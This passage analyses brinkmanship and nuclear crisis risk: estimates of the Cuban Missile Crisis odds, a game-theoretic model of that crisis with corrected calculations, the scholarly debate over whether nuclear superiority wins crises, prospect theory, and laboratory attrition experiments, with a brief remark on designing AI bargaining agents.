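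A reputation for firmness can replace many small risks of disaster with one large one. Whether this reduces the total risk depends on how long the reputation lasts and whether both sides try to acquire one. The large risk recurs each time a reputation fades and has to be rebuilt, or a new leader or a new version of an agent has to earn it again.

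## How likely was nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis and other Cold War crises?

Applying the calculations about repeated crises to history requires an estimate of the risk of nuclear war in a single crisis. Estimates for the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 range from one in a thousand to 60%, but they do not all measure the same risk. The risk run was the actual chance that the crisis would end in nuclear war. The risk perceived was the participants' own estimate of that chance. The risk knowingly accepted was the part of the perceived risk that a leader chose to run rather than concede. These can differ greatly. For example, President John F. Kennedy did not know about a Soviet nuclear torpedo, so he could not have knowingly accepted the risk it posed.

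### October 1962

In the late summer of 1962, the Soviet Union began secretly placing nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach Washington. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 and 15 October, and Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, later called ExComm. At first they seriously discussed only air strikes and an invasion. By 20 October most of them preferred to start with a naval blockade. Kennedy announced it on television on the 22nd, and it took effect on the 24th.

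Dixit and colleagues see the blockade as brinkmanship in Schelling's sense. It was unlikely to start a nuclear war at once, but it set in motion ships, aircraft and local commanders that neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, fully controlled.

Leaders on both sides had the least control over events on Saturday 27 October. An American U-2 spy plane got lost over the Arctic and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, notes that the American fighters' only air-to-air missiles had nuclear warheads. About an hour after the plane got lost, a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. The local Soviet commander had read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended.

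On the same day, American destroyers used practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, a member of the crew, told a conference in Havana in 2002 that three officers had to agree before firing, and that one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. The historian Serhii Plokhy gave a different account in 2021, in which the submarine had already surfaced when American aircraft dropped flares to light their photographs. The captain thought he was under attack and ordered the crew to dive and ready the torpedo. A signal officer had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight, so Arkhipov was still outside and saw the American destroyer signal an apology. The captain then cancelled the order.

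In the first account, a rule and one man's judgement stopped the crew from firing the nuclear torpedo, and in the second a blocked hatchway did. Hellman thinks 25% would be a reasonable estimate of the chance that the crew would use the torpedo, because one of the two officers in the account he follows wanted to. His estimate is a rough guess from a single disputed event. Estimating the risk of nuclear war would also require guessing how the United States would have responded.

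An American invasion would have created a separate danger, because Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons to use against it. The Harvard Gazette (2007) reports that Soviet field commanders could fire these without further orders from the Kremlin. But Dixit and colleagues cite evidence that Moscow told its commander to repel an attack by all means except nuclear weapons. The Soviet leadership twice drafted orders allowing him to use them, but cancelled both before sending them. He might have been able to fire the weapons even without authority.

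On the Saturday evening, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, gave the Soviet ambassador a letter offering a US promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles and bombers from the island. The United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey a few months later if the Soviets kept this part secret. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on Sunday morning, and seems to have decided on it before the letter reached him. The two governments argued about the details until 20 November.

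Both sides gave something up in the Cuban Missile Crisis, so it was not quite a game of Chicken in which one driver swerved. The United States gave up its missiles in Turkey, although they were obsolete and it already wanted to replace them with a submarine.

### What the participants thought the odds were

Two estimates are attributed to Kennedy. He is supposed to have thought the chance of war was 20% on the day the blockade took effect, a figure Dixit and colleagues take from Michael Dobbs's 2008 history of the crisis. Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen reported the more famous estimate, "between one out of three and even", in his 1965 biography of the president. The political scientist Graham Allison repeated it on the first page of his 1971 study of the crisis. By 2007 the Harvard Gazette was giving the same range as the odds "historians" had arrived at in hindsight. These three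 accounts probably all repeat one remark by Kennedy rather than giving independent estimates.

| Person | Estimate | When he formed it | How we know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 20% | 24 October 1962 | Dobbs's history, 2008 |
| Kennedy | Between one in three and even | After the crisis | Sorensen's report of his words |
| Daniel Ellsberg and his immediate superiors | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | During the crisis | Ellsberg's memoir, 2017 |
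| Paul Nitze, ExComm member | 1 in 10 | Apparently during the crisis | Ellsberg's memoir |
| Douglas Dillon, treasury secretary | No real risk of a nuclear exchange | During the crisis | His later recollection |
| McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser | 1 in 100 | Looking back | His own statement |
| Ellsberg | Above 1 in 10 on 27 October | Looking back | Ellsberg's memoir |

Other participants gave no figure but remembered being afraid. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought he might not live out the week. Sorensen said of that weekend, "We thought Saturday would be the last day on earth" (The Daily Princetonian, *JFK speechwriter recalls Cuba crisis*, 2006). These memories are good evidence that the danger felt real, but what people learned afterwards may have coloured their later accounts.

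The estimates also refer to different events. Kennedy's odds were for war, while Dillon and Bundy were talking about nuclear war. If Kennedy thought a war had a 50% chance of staying conventional, his figure would imply a 17–25% risk of nuclear war, still far above Bundy's 1%.

Differences in information explain more of the gap. Ellsberg, then a young analyst in one of the working groups, reasoned that Khrushchev would have to back down because the United States was so much stronger. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* estimates that the United States could have launched about 3,000 nuclear weapons in a first salvo and the Soviet Union about 250. Ellsberg was astonished to hear that senior officials thought war much more likely than he did. He came to agree with them once he learned how little control the leaders had. Milan's blog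 post *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes a passage in which he gives two of the reasons for his later figure. One is the submarine, whose torpedo no American knew about on 27 October 1962, and the other is that Cuban anti-aircraft gunners were improving their aim by the hour.

Bundy was in ExComm and had decades to learn these facts, but he still thought the risk small. In the Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*, he accepts that the risk was greater than at any time before or since, but calls it fairly small because both leaders were painfully aware of what a nuclear exchange would do. Ellsberg agrees that the leaders were cautious and meant no harm, but disagrees about how much their caution could achieve when other people were handling the weapons.

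None of these figures measures the risk that Kennedy knowingly accepted. If he had chosen to run a one-in-three risk of nuclear war rather than leave the missiles in Cuba, his tolerated risk R would have been at least one third, and his stakes ratio θ, which is R/(1 − R), at least one half. Removing the missiles would then have been worth at least half as much to him as avoiding a nuclear war, which is hard to believe. On 16 October, McNamara told ExComm that he saw a domestic political problem, not a military one, and Kennedy remarked that it made no difference whether a missile came from the Soviet Union or from 90 miles away.

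Kennedy more likely accepted a smaller risk when he chose the blockade, then saw the danger grow. In the second week he nearly always chose the mildest option that ExComm discussed, and on the Saturday he offered to give up the missiles in Turkey. Both suggest that he was unwilling to accept the odds he later described.

### A model with one step for each day

Dixit and colleagues tried to calculate the risk with a war of attrition that has thirteen steps, one for each day from 16 to 28 October. On each day, both sides decide whether to concede. If neither does, disaster happens with a probability that rises each day; otherwise the crisis continues. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier game of Chicken, where C is each side's loss in a disaster, with W and L set to 1. Each side knows its own C, but thinks its rival's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A side with C below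 1 would rather have the disaster than concede, so each side thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival will never concede.

The sides with most to lose concede first. For each day there is a threshold, and a side concedes if its C is above it. Dixit and colleagues find the thresholds by working backwards from the Sunday, when disaster is certain unless somebody concedes. Let q be the chance that the rival concedes that day. Conceding then costs 1 if the rival holds out and nothing if it concedes too, while holding out gains 1 with probability q and loses C otherwise. The two choices are equally good when

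q = (1 − q)(C − 1).

In the solution, q on the Sunday is 16% and the threshold is 1.19. On earlier days the calculation is similar, except that a side that holds out may get another chance to concede the next day.

| Date | Assumed risk if neither side concedes | A side concedes if its C is above | Chance that each side concedes | Chance of disaster that day, if the crisis gets that far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
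| 16 October | 1% | 9.9 | 1.5% | 1% |
| 20 October | 6% | 5.9 | 14% | 4.5% |
| 22 October | 10% | 4.3 | 14% | 7% |
| 24 October | 20% | 2.9 | 18% | 13% |
| 26 October | 50% | 1.8 | 23% | 30% |
| 27 October | 75% | 1.4 | 21% | 46% |
| 28 October | 100% | 1.2 | 16% | 71% |

Dixit and colleagues stress that the daily risks in the second column are informed guesses. They chose the middle figures to fit Kennedy's estimates of 20% or more, but Kennedy was presumably thinking of the whole crisis, while they use 20% as the risk for one day. They set the last figure to 100% because American invasion plans would have gone ahead if the Soviets had held out. Sorensen was less sure. He later said that Kennedy might instead have turned to the United Nations or tightened the blockade, although he admitted that this might not have been possible for long.

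The result for the Saturday, nearly 50%, depends directly on these guesses, because it is the assumed 75% risk multiplied by the 62% chance that neither side concedes that day. If the assumed risk had been 30% and the sides had conceded just as often, the result would have been 19%.

Dixit and colleagues also report that the cumulative probability of disaster over the thirteen days was nearly 60%, but this figure does not follow from the rest of their model. On each day, their running total accounts for the chance that somebody conceded the day before, but not for concessions on earlier days, so it keeps adding risk from crises that would already have ended. Multiplying out all the daily probabilities gives a total risk of about 16%, as seen from the start of the crisis.

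The corrected figure hardly depends on the daily risks. If the danger rises continuously instead of in daily steps, the neutrality result applies. With W and L equal to 1 and a largest possible C of M, the chance of disaster is

2(M − 1 − ln M)/(M − 1)²,

which is 16.5% when M is 10. It does depend on the guess about M. The risk is 30% if M is 5 and 9% if M is 20, the two ends of the range that Dixit and colleagues tried.

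A crisis that lasts until the final Sunday is much more dangerous than average. With the assumed daily risks, two sides that both held out through Saturday would have had a 96% chance of disaster by then. The model also implies that only about one crisis in 190 would reach Saturday. Either the world was extremely lucky, or the model does not describe the crisis well.

Dixit and colleagues offer two explanations for the length of the crisis. Both sides may have had a low C, or both may have underestimated the danger until the last two days. The second seems more plausible, given what Kennedy and Khrushchev did once they saw how little they controlled. The crisis may also have lasted because the Soviet leadership kept looking for a better deal after it had privately decided to give way. It had decided by 22 October not to let the crisis lead to war, and by the 25th it was willing to withdraw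 in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, but the Americans didn't know this. In the model a concession ends the danger at once, but here the danger went on rising for days after the Soviet decision.

### Could war have started without a leader choosing it?

The model assumes that the leaders could reduce the danger only by conceding. Some scholars think this exaggerates how far leaders can lose control of events. Jacques Hymans describes the dispute in his introduction to *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023).

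The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued at the end of the Cold War that the idea of inadvertent war rests largely on one episode, the July 1914 crisis. On his reading, the German chancellor Bethmann Hollweg gave up trying to keep the peace and let events take their course, rather than losing control of them. Trachtenberg also thought the idea was dangerous, because a leader who can blame impersonal forces has less reason to be careful. Other historians and political scientists dispute his account of 1914.

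Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott list three ways in which chance might enter a nuclear crisis: an accident, a leader's loss of self-control, and a loss of control over other people. They argue that in each case somebody still has to decide. A leader who hears about a radar fault, for example, chooses how to respond. They attribute the uncertainty to human decisions under fear and stress, which are hard to predict, and they don't conclude that brinkmanship is safe.

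Joshua Rovner goes further and raises the possibility that threats of this kind do little either to win concessions or to cause escalation. Pauly and McDermott replied that they agreed in principle but thought the net effect was still unclear.

The events of 27 October support both camps. ExComm had agreed four days earlier that if a Soviet missile shot down a U-2, the United States would attack the site that fired it. When a missile did shoot one down, Kennedy held back, which infuriated his military chiefs. At another point, the air force general Curtis LeMay sent nuclear bombers beyond their usual turning points without Kennedy's permission, and Khrushchev only protested. Either provocation might have set off a chain of retaliation, but in both cases a leader who did not want a war chose not to escalate.

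On the submarine, however, the decision belonged to a captain who could not reach Moscow in time and may have thought that war had already begun. The fighter pilots over Alaska also had nuclear missiles and only their own discipline to stop them from firing. Somebody would still have made a choice, but it would not have been Kennedy or Khrushchev. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) describes control over events as spread across many layers of both militaries. For a bargainer judging the danger, a stranger's decision under stress is not very different from chance.

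The critics give a good reason to lower estimates of the risk that an incident would lead to full nuclear war, since most such escalation would involve leaders' decisions at some point. They give less reason to lower estimates of the risk of a first nuclear shot. They also cast doubt on how the model adds up the daily risks. Kennedy's restraint after the loss of the U-2 suggests that leaders become more careful as the danger becomes obvious, whereas in the model the danger rises steeply whatever they do.

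In *A Game-Theoretic History of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Zagare objects to Schelling's whole approach of explaining the crisis as a contest in risk-taking, which he judges inconsistent with what most historians now think happened. Part of the difficulty is that such a contest has a winner and a loser, but Kennedy and Khrushchev both looked for a compromise before either had shown that he would tolerate more risk than the other.

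### Berlin, 1973, 1983 and Ukraine

A year before the Cuban crisis, Soviet and American tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie in Berlin. A US Army history, quoted by Hellman, concludes that tensions "nearly escalated to the point of war". Any tank commander could have started a firefight without authorization. *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, concludes that the superpowers came very close to nuclear war in both the Berlin and Cuban crises.

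The nuclear balance was even more lopsided in 1961. According to The American Prospect (1994), the United States then had 185 intercontinental missiles, and American intelligence found only four on the Soviet side. A large advantage does not stop a frightened tank commander from firing, and it may make the weaker side readier to use its weapons before it loses them. The danger in Berlin was therefore not necessarily tiny, though Ellsberg's early reasoning about Cuba would imply that it was.

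In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev suggested that the Soviet Union might send troops to the Middle East on its own, and the United States put its forces on alert around the world. The alert was a deliberate signal, and the officials who ordered it saw at least some of the risk. President Nixon's role in such decisions is less clear. Two weeks earlier, his adviser Henry Kissinger had put off a call from the British prime minister because Nixon was, in Kissinger's word, "loaded".

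In November 1983, the NATO exercise Able Archer rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some Soviet forces increased their readiness in response. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders seriously feared an attack. If they did, NATO was running a risk that it neither perceived nor accepted. The exercise was not brinkmanship, because nobody was using it to press a demand.

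In October 2022, eight months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, President Biden said that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was at its highest since the Cuban crisis. His statement ranked the risk but gave no probability. The danger had also changed, since people mostly feared that Russia might use a single small nuclear weapon on the battlefield, which would not necessarily have led to the disaster that Kennedy had in mind. Janice Gross Stein, writing with Hymans and colleagues, points out that the United States warned that it would respond to a nuclear strike with severe conventional force, rather than answering Russia's nuclear threats with its own. She regards this as a way to influence Russia's choice and to slow escalation if the warning failed. Pauly and McDermott accept that such restraint may have limited the war, but add that luck may have played a bigger part than "anyone is comfortable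 acknowledging".

### Why survival says little about the risk

None of these crises ended in nuclear war, but that is only weak evidence that the danger was small, because a peaceful ending was likely under most of the estimates. If an observer before October 1962 had thought the risk equally likely to be 1% or 33%, the peaceful ending should have lowered the probability of the 33% figure only from 50% to 40%.

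If the alternatives had instead been 1% and the 96% implied by the model's daily risks, the observer should now give the 96% figure a probability of only 4%. This is another reason to think those daily risks were too high.

The evidence also suffers from survivorship bias. Historians can study only the nuclear crises that their own societies survived, and the memoirs come from people whose gambles succeeded and who may credit their judgement for what was luck. Some people infer that survival is no evidence at all about the risk, because if a war would have killed everybody, anyone observing must be in a world that avoided it, however large the risk was. That argument is weaker for 1962. The Harvard Gazette gives an estimate of 100 million deaths, which would have left most of the world's three billion people alive to record that deterrence had failed.

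The near misses that Hellman recommends studying are difficult to interpret because an incident that stopped short of war may show either that the safeguards worked or that they almost failed. The first account of the submarine incident, in which Arkhipov refused, suggests that a safeguard worked, while the second, in which the signal officer got stuck, suggests luck. Historians have also searched October 1962 more thoroughly than quieter months, so they have found more incidents there. However, the nuclear torpedo remained secret for forty years, and other incidents may still be undisclosed.

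### From single crises to annual risk

Hellman uses near misses to estimate that the risk of a major nuclear war is about 1% per year. He means this only as an order of magnitude, covering a range from a third of a percent to 3%. A child who lives 85 years would have a 25% chance of experiencing a nuclear war at the bottom of that range and a 92% chance at the top.

Hellman reaches the figure by ruling out higher and lower ones. A risk of 10% a year would be too high, because the world has gone 66 years without a nuclear war since 1955, when he dates the start of deterrence. A risk of 0.1% would be too low, because it would mean present policies could continue for about a thousand years before a nuclear war became likely. At the rate of one crisis as serious as Cuba in 66 years, a thousand years would bring about fifteen, and Hellman thinks at least one of them would probably lead to nuclear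 war.

The second step depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. If each such crisis carried a one-in-three risk of war, the chance that at least one of fifteen would lead to war would be over 99%. With Bundy's figure of one in 100, that chance would be 14%, and Hellman's argument would no longer rule out an annual risk of 0.1% or less. The table shows the annual risk from crises of this kind alone, if one occurs every 66 years on average.

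| Risk of nuclear war per crisis | Annual risk | Risk over 85 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Bundy) | 0.015% | 1.3% |
| 10% (Nitze) | 0.15% | 12% |
| 16% (the thirteen-step model, corrected) | 0.24% | 19% |
| 33% (Kennedy, lower figure) | 0.5% | 35% |
| 50% (Kennedy, upper figure) | 0.8% | 48% |

Even with Kennedy's upper figure, the annual risk is below 1%. It reaches 1% only with other sources of danger added, such as smaller crises and false alarms in quiet times. Hellman believes these matter, since he attributes only somewhat more than 10% of the total risk since 1955 to the worst month of the Cuban crisis. In 2008 he separately estimated how often dangerous events begin, how often they grow into a major crisis, and how often such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon. For the last estimate he used a range of 1% to 50%, about as wide as the disagreement among Kennedy's advisers.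 He now suggests asking panels of experts for a full probability distribution instead.

The frequency of such crises is uncertain too, because the estimate rests on a single case. If they occurred every 20 years on average, there would still be a 16% chance of seeing no more than one in 66 years.

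## Does the side that accepts more risk win?

In Sorokin and Winter's model with private stakes, the side with the higher stakes ratio holds out longer, so it wins unless disaster comes first. Real crises are a poor test of this because nobody can observe how much risk a government would have accepted, and researchers may infer it from the result. Pauly and McDermott, for example, write that Khrushchev proved less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the risk of escalation in 1962. If the evidence for this is that Khrushchev removed his missiles, the side that accepted more risk won by definition. A fair test needs a factor that researchers can measure before the crisis and that should change how much risk a side will tolerate.

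### Nuclear superiority in twenty crises

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that a state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent expects to lose less in a nuclear war. This smaller expected loss raises the stakes ratio θ, so that state should tolerate more risk and win more often.

Kroenig studied twenty crises between nuclear-armed states, from the Korean War to the Indian–Pakistani standoff of 2001, using data from the International Crisis Behavior project. He divided them into pairs of opposing states and counted each pair once from each side, which gave 52 observations. His statistical model controlled for conventional strength, the ability to retaliate after a first strike, and the political stakes, which he approximated by nearness to the crisis. Nuclear superiority had a positive and statistically significant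 effect on a state's success. Kroenig reported in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013) that superior states achieved their basic goals 53% of the time and inferior states 15%. His later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, reports that superior states are more than ten times as likely to succeed, although the earlier percentages differ only by a factor of about 3.5.

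The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann offer a different interpretation of the same crises. The table groups the crises by the outcomes Sechser and Fuhrmann list.

| Outcome | Number | Crises |
|---|---|---|
| Superior side won | 10 | Suez 1956, Cuba 1962, Congo 1964, Six-Day War 1967, Cienfuegos 1970, Yom Kippur 1973, Afghanistan 1979, Taiwan Strait 1995, Kargil 1999, Indian Parliament attack 2001 |
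| Inferior side won | 2 | Berlin Wall 1961, Angola 1975 |
| Nobody won | 8 | Korea 1950, Berlin deadline 1958, Sino-Soviet border 1969, Egyptian–Israeli war of attrition 1970, Able Archer 1983, Nicaragua 1984, Kashmir 1990, Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests 1998 |

The superior side won ten of the twelve crises that had a winner. If superiority made no difference, the superior side would win at least that many only about 2% of the time. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare superiority to a coin flip, pointing out that the superior side won only half of all the crises, but a coin flip would give the inferior side as many wins, and it had two.

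That calculation treats the crises as independent, but they were not. Seven of the superior side's ten victories went to the United States and two to India. The United States was also rich and had strong conventional forces and many allies. With so few countries in the sample, a statistical model cannot reliably separate the effect of a larger arsenal from the United States' other advantages.

It is also unclear whether superiority should much change the risk a state tolerates. Suppose prevailing is worth 1 more than conceding, and nuclear war is worth 90 less than conceding to one state and 100 less to the other. The first state tolerates a risk of 1.10% and the second 0.99%. If the second valued the prize a fifth more highly, it would tolerate 1.19%, more than the first. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Charles Glaser objects that Kroenig has not overturned the older argument that superiority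 doesn't matter once each side can destroy the other. Kroenig has a partial answer in the war-of-attrition model, where a small advantage that both sides recognise can make the weaker one quit at the start.

### Two hundred threats and a different answer

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published in the same journal issue as Kroenig's study, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined more than 200 compellent threats, which demand that an opponent change the status quo, whereas deterrent threats warn it not to. Nuclear states' threats succeeded 20% of the time and other states' more than 30%. Tests that controlled for other factors also showed no nuclear advantage. In *Roadmap for Part III*, part of a later book, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) add that nuclear states do not get better settlements in territorial disputes either.

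Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are bad at seizing things, and that carrying out a nuclear threat would do the threatener more harm than the prize is worth. Pakistan could not take Kashmir with nuclear weapons without killing people it regards as its own and making some of the land uninhabitable. Pakistan has also lived without Kashmir for decades, so a threat to destroy New Delhi over it would be hard to believe. Kroenig replied that deterrence theorists have acknowledged this credibility problem since 1960, and that brinkmanship is their solution.

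The two studies mostly address different questions. Kroenig compares states with larger and smaller nuclear arsenals, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't. Sechser and Fuhrmann's examples of failed American threats include Panama in 1989 and Serbia in 1999. Neither country could have destroyed the United States, so neither dispute involved a risk of nuclear war between the two sides. These cases are evidence about whether nuclear weapons help a state coerce others, but not about whether the side that tolerates more nuclear risk wins.

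Kroenig's sample has the opposite problem, because it includes crises in which nobody made a coercive demand. In the Congo in 1964, the United States flew in Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages held by Soviet-backed rebels. The Soviets protested, and Kroenig counts the crisis as an American victory. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, object that the Soviets conceded nothing. Kroenig defends his sample by arguing that researchers often cannot tell compellence from deterrence. The Cuban crisis, for example, was compellence if the status quo included the Soviet missiles, and deterrence if it did not. This ambiguity justifies including Cuba but not the Congo, where there was no coercive demand to classify.

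### How coding changes the result

The most important coding dispute is over how to treat allies. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kroenig compared the Soviet arsenal separately with those of Britain and France. The Soviet Union had more weapons than either, so one Western defeat produced four observations in favour of his theory. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that both countries were relying on the American arsenal, and report that the effect of superiority disappears once they take alliances into account. Kroenig answers that allies do not always act together. At Suez in 1956, the United States pressed Britain and France to withdraw. This is a good reason not to pool allies' arsenals in every crisis, but the three Western powers were on the same side in Berlin. Kroenig's better reply is that his main result holds when he removes every state with a nuclear-armed protector.

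Sechser and Fuhrmann also object that counting each pair twice inflates the sample. Kroenig says this is standard practice, because both sides in a crisis may reach their goals, or neither may. He adds that if each crisis is counted once, at least one superior state succeeded in 55% of them and at least one inferior state in 20%. The pattern therefore does not depend on counting pairs twice, but twenty crises still provide much less information than 52 independent ones would.

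In a later reanalysis, *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins and colleagues found that the result did not hold under reasonable alternative codings and models, and that the original study greatly understated its uncertainty. *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* describes another reanalysis by Logan, who objected to measuring the nuclear balance by counting stockpiles. In one year the United States had 11,232 strategic warheads, but barely half were loaded on anything that could deliver them. With other measures, Logan found no significant effect.

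Individual cases matter a great deal in a sample this small. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) disputes the usual account of Cuba, the Sino-Soviet border conflict, the Yom Kippur War and Kargil. Kroenig counts all four as victories for the superior side (he recodes the 1969 border conflict as a Soviet win). If superiority did not decide them, only seven of the eleven crises in which he counts a superior state as successful could still support his argument. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that findings conflict because nuclear crises do not all work in the same way, so the average depends on which ones a researcher includes.

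### Why success rates mislead

Kroenig's strongest complaint about the threat data is that, as he reads them, states without nuclear weapons make more successful threats than states with them, and conventional weakness also appears to help. He concluded that something was wrong with the data. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that researchers should judge data by how they were collected, and that weak states have good reasons to resist powerful ones, such as protecting their reputation.

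A simpler explanation is that states choose how much to demand. A strong state that demands 80% of a territory and a weak one that demands 20% might each succeed half the time, although the strong one gets far more. Attitude to risk also affects how much a state demands. In the earlier one-offer example, the cautious proposer succeeded more often than the risk-neutral one but earned less on average. A low success rate may therefore mean that a state accepts more risk, not that it bargains badly. Neither data set measures how large the demands were.

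States also choose which crises to enter. Downes and Glaser (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that both camps neglect this. A state that can see it is outmatched will usually stay out, so the crises that occur are between well-matched states and their outcomes are hard to predict. This agrees with Powell's argument about known tolerances. Since the number of weapons on each side is roughly public, superiority might have most of its effect in disputes that never became crises and so are in neither data set.

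### Measuring attitude to risk itself

An arsenal is at best an indirect measure of tolerated risk. In the 1980s the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita tried to measure states' attitudes to risk from their alliances. He estimated how vulnerable a state was with its existing alliances, and compared this with the most and least vulnerable it could have been with different ones. His index is

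(2 × actual − highest − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

which runs from −1 for a state that has made itself as safe as possible to +1 for one as exposed as possible. If the lowest possible vulnerability is 0, the highest 100 and the actual figure 75, the index is 0.5. Bueno de Mesquita treated such a state as risk-acceptant, on the reasoning that it could have bought more safety by making concessions to potential allies.

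This index is useful because it doesn't use the outcome of the crisis it is meant to explain. But a state may be exposed because nobody will ally with it or because its neighbours are hostile, and the index would then count weakness or isolation as a taste for risk.

In 1992 Paul Huth, Scott Bennett and Christopher Gelpi argued that uncertainty about the international system should make risk-averse leaders of great powers less willing to start disputes and risk-acceptant leaders more willing. They reported evidence that the effect of uncertainty did depend on leaders' attitude to risk. Their evidence is about who starts disputes, and the more risk-acceptant side could start more of them without winning more.

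Even a perfect record of behaviour would not be enough to determine why a state accepted a given risk, since a cautious state with a large prize at stake may accept as much risk as a risk-neutral state with a smaller one. A state may also hold out because it expects to win the conventional fighting, not because it accepts more nuclear risk. *Threading the Needle* argues that nuclear superiority should have only a limited role in crisis bargaining, since a state can sometimes coerce a nuclear rival by threatening a limited conventional success. Comparing the same leader's behaviour across several crises would help if the stakes and the military balance varied in known ways, but few leaders face more than one or two nuclear crises.

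### Leaders who differ from each other and from themselves

In the models, each side tolerates a fixed level of risk. Pauly and McDermott argue that leaders differ both in how much risk they will tolerate and in how well they control their emotions. A leader who had planned to stop at a 5% risk might go further after a humiliation, or stop sooner out of fear. An opponent who cannot rule out the angry response may concede to avoid it. A leader with poor self-control might therefore win without deciding to accept a large risk.

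Leaders may also misjudge a disaster because of what the psychologist Paul Slovic calls psychic numbing, in which people's concern for victims grows much more slowly than the number of victims. If a leader feels that 100 million deaths are only slightly worse than 10 million, making war more destructive will barely lower the risk that leader tolerates.

A more basic objection to treating people as cautious comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and often gamble to avoid a loss. In one of their experiments, 80% of subjects preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred the gamble.

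This can reverse the effect of square-root utility. With the usual payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, suppose a leader feels entitled to 2. Conceding then feels like a loss of 1, and disaster like a loss of 2. If the pain of a loss grows with its square root, the leader's tolerated risk is

(0 − (−1)) / (0 − (−√2)) = 1/√2 ≈ 71%.

A bargainer with square-root utility who counts gains from zero tolerates a 29% risk of disaster, compared with 50% for a risk-neutral bargainer. In the war of attrition, two leaders who felt entitled to the prize would reach disaster 55% of the time, compared with 33% for two risk-neutral leaders.

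The dispute over how to classify the Cuban crisis also matters here. Kennedy could regard the missiles in Cuba as a loss because they had not been there before, while Khrushchev could regard removing them as a loss once they had arrived. Both leaders might then have taken more risk than they would have if they had seen themselves as seeking a gain.

However, under prospect theory, people also give small probabilities too much weight. In the same 1979 paper, 83% of subjects preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. Tversky and Kahneman's average estimates from 1992 cover both effects. By those estimates, a leader who felt entitled to the prize would tolerate about a 64% risk of disaster with the payoffs above. If disaster were a hundred times as bad as conceding, that leader would tolerate only 0.3%, compared with 1% for a risk-neutral agent. People may thus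 be bolder than a risk-neutral agent when the disaster is moderate and more cautious when it is enormous. These estimates come from choices about money, so they are a weak guide to how a president would act in a nuclear crisis.

### Agents whose attitude to risk is designed

Kroenig remarked that researchers could draw stronger conclusions if they could assign nuclear superiority at random, which is impossible with states. With AI agents, a designer could assign attitudes to risk at random, keep the stakes and each side's strength the same, and run the crisis thousands of times. This would avoid most of the confusion in the historical record, provided the agents behaved as designed.

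The record is of limited use for predicting how such agents would do. None of Kroenig's twenty crises ended in nuclear war, so his data include victories by states that ran risks but none of the disasters those risks might have caused. A designer who copied the winners could end up with a policy that does very badly on average.

A state that accepted more risk and won usually won because its opponent gave way. A risk-neutral agent facing a copy of itself could not count on that, so past victories over cautious governments would be a poor guide to how often a confrontation between two such agents would end in disaster.

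## How people behave in laboratory games of Chicken and attrition

In a laboratory, unlike in a real crisis, the experimenter can set the payoffs and see who conceded and when. Researchers can then compare people's behavior with that of the risk-neutral bargainers in the models. But the prizes are small, and in most of these games the worst outcome is an ordinary loss.

### How long people hold out

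For *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) had 282 people in Mannheim compete in pairs for a prize of 100 points, worth half a euro. In the main version, a war of attrition, both players paid for every second they stayed in, and the prize went to whoever stayed in longer. Each player knew their own cost per second but knew only the range from which the computer had drawn their rival's, which was 2.2 to 4.4 points in most sessions.

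The players faced a steady loss instead of a risk of disaster, which makes no difference to a risk-neutral side if the average cost is the same. In equilibrium, a risk-neutral player who pays c points per second quits after

45.5 × ln(c / (2c − 4.4)) seconds,

which is about 18 seconds if c is 3.3 and 65 seconds if c is 2.5.

People who watched their costs rise on a screen held out for about 18% less time than predicted, and they did not come closer to the prediction over 24 rounds. A tacit agreement to spare each other does not explain this gap, because people who met a new rival every round quit just as early.

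A shortfall of this size would only modestly reduce the risk of disaster in brinkmanship. In Sorokin and Winter's example with private stakes, if danger built up at a steady rate and both sides held out for 18% less time, the chance of disaster would fall from 13% to 11%. That is still well above the 6.6% for two sides with square-root utility.

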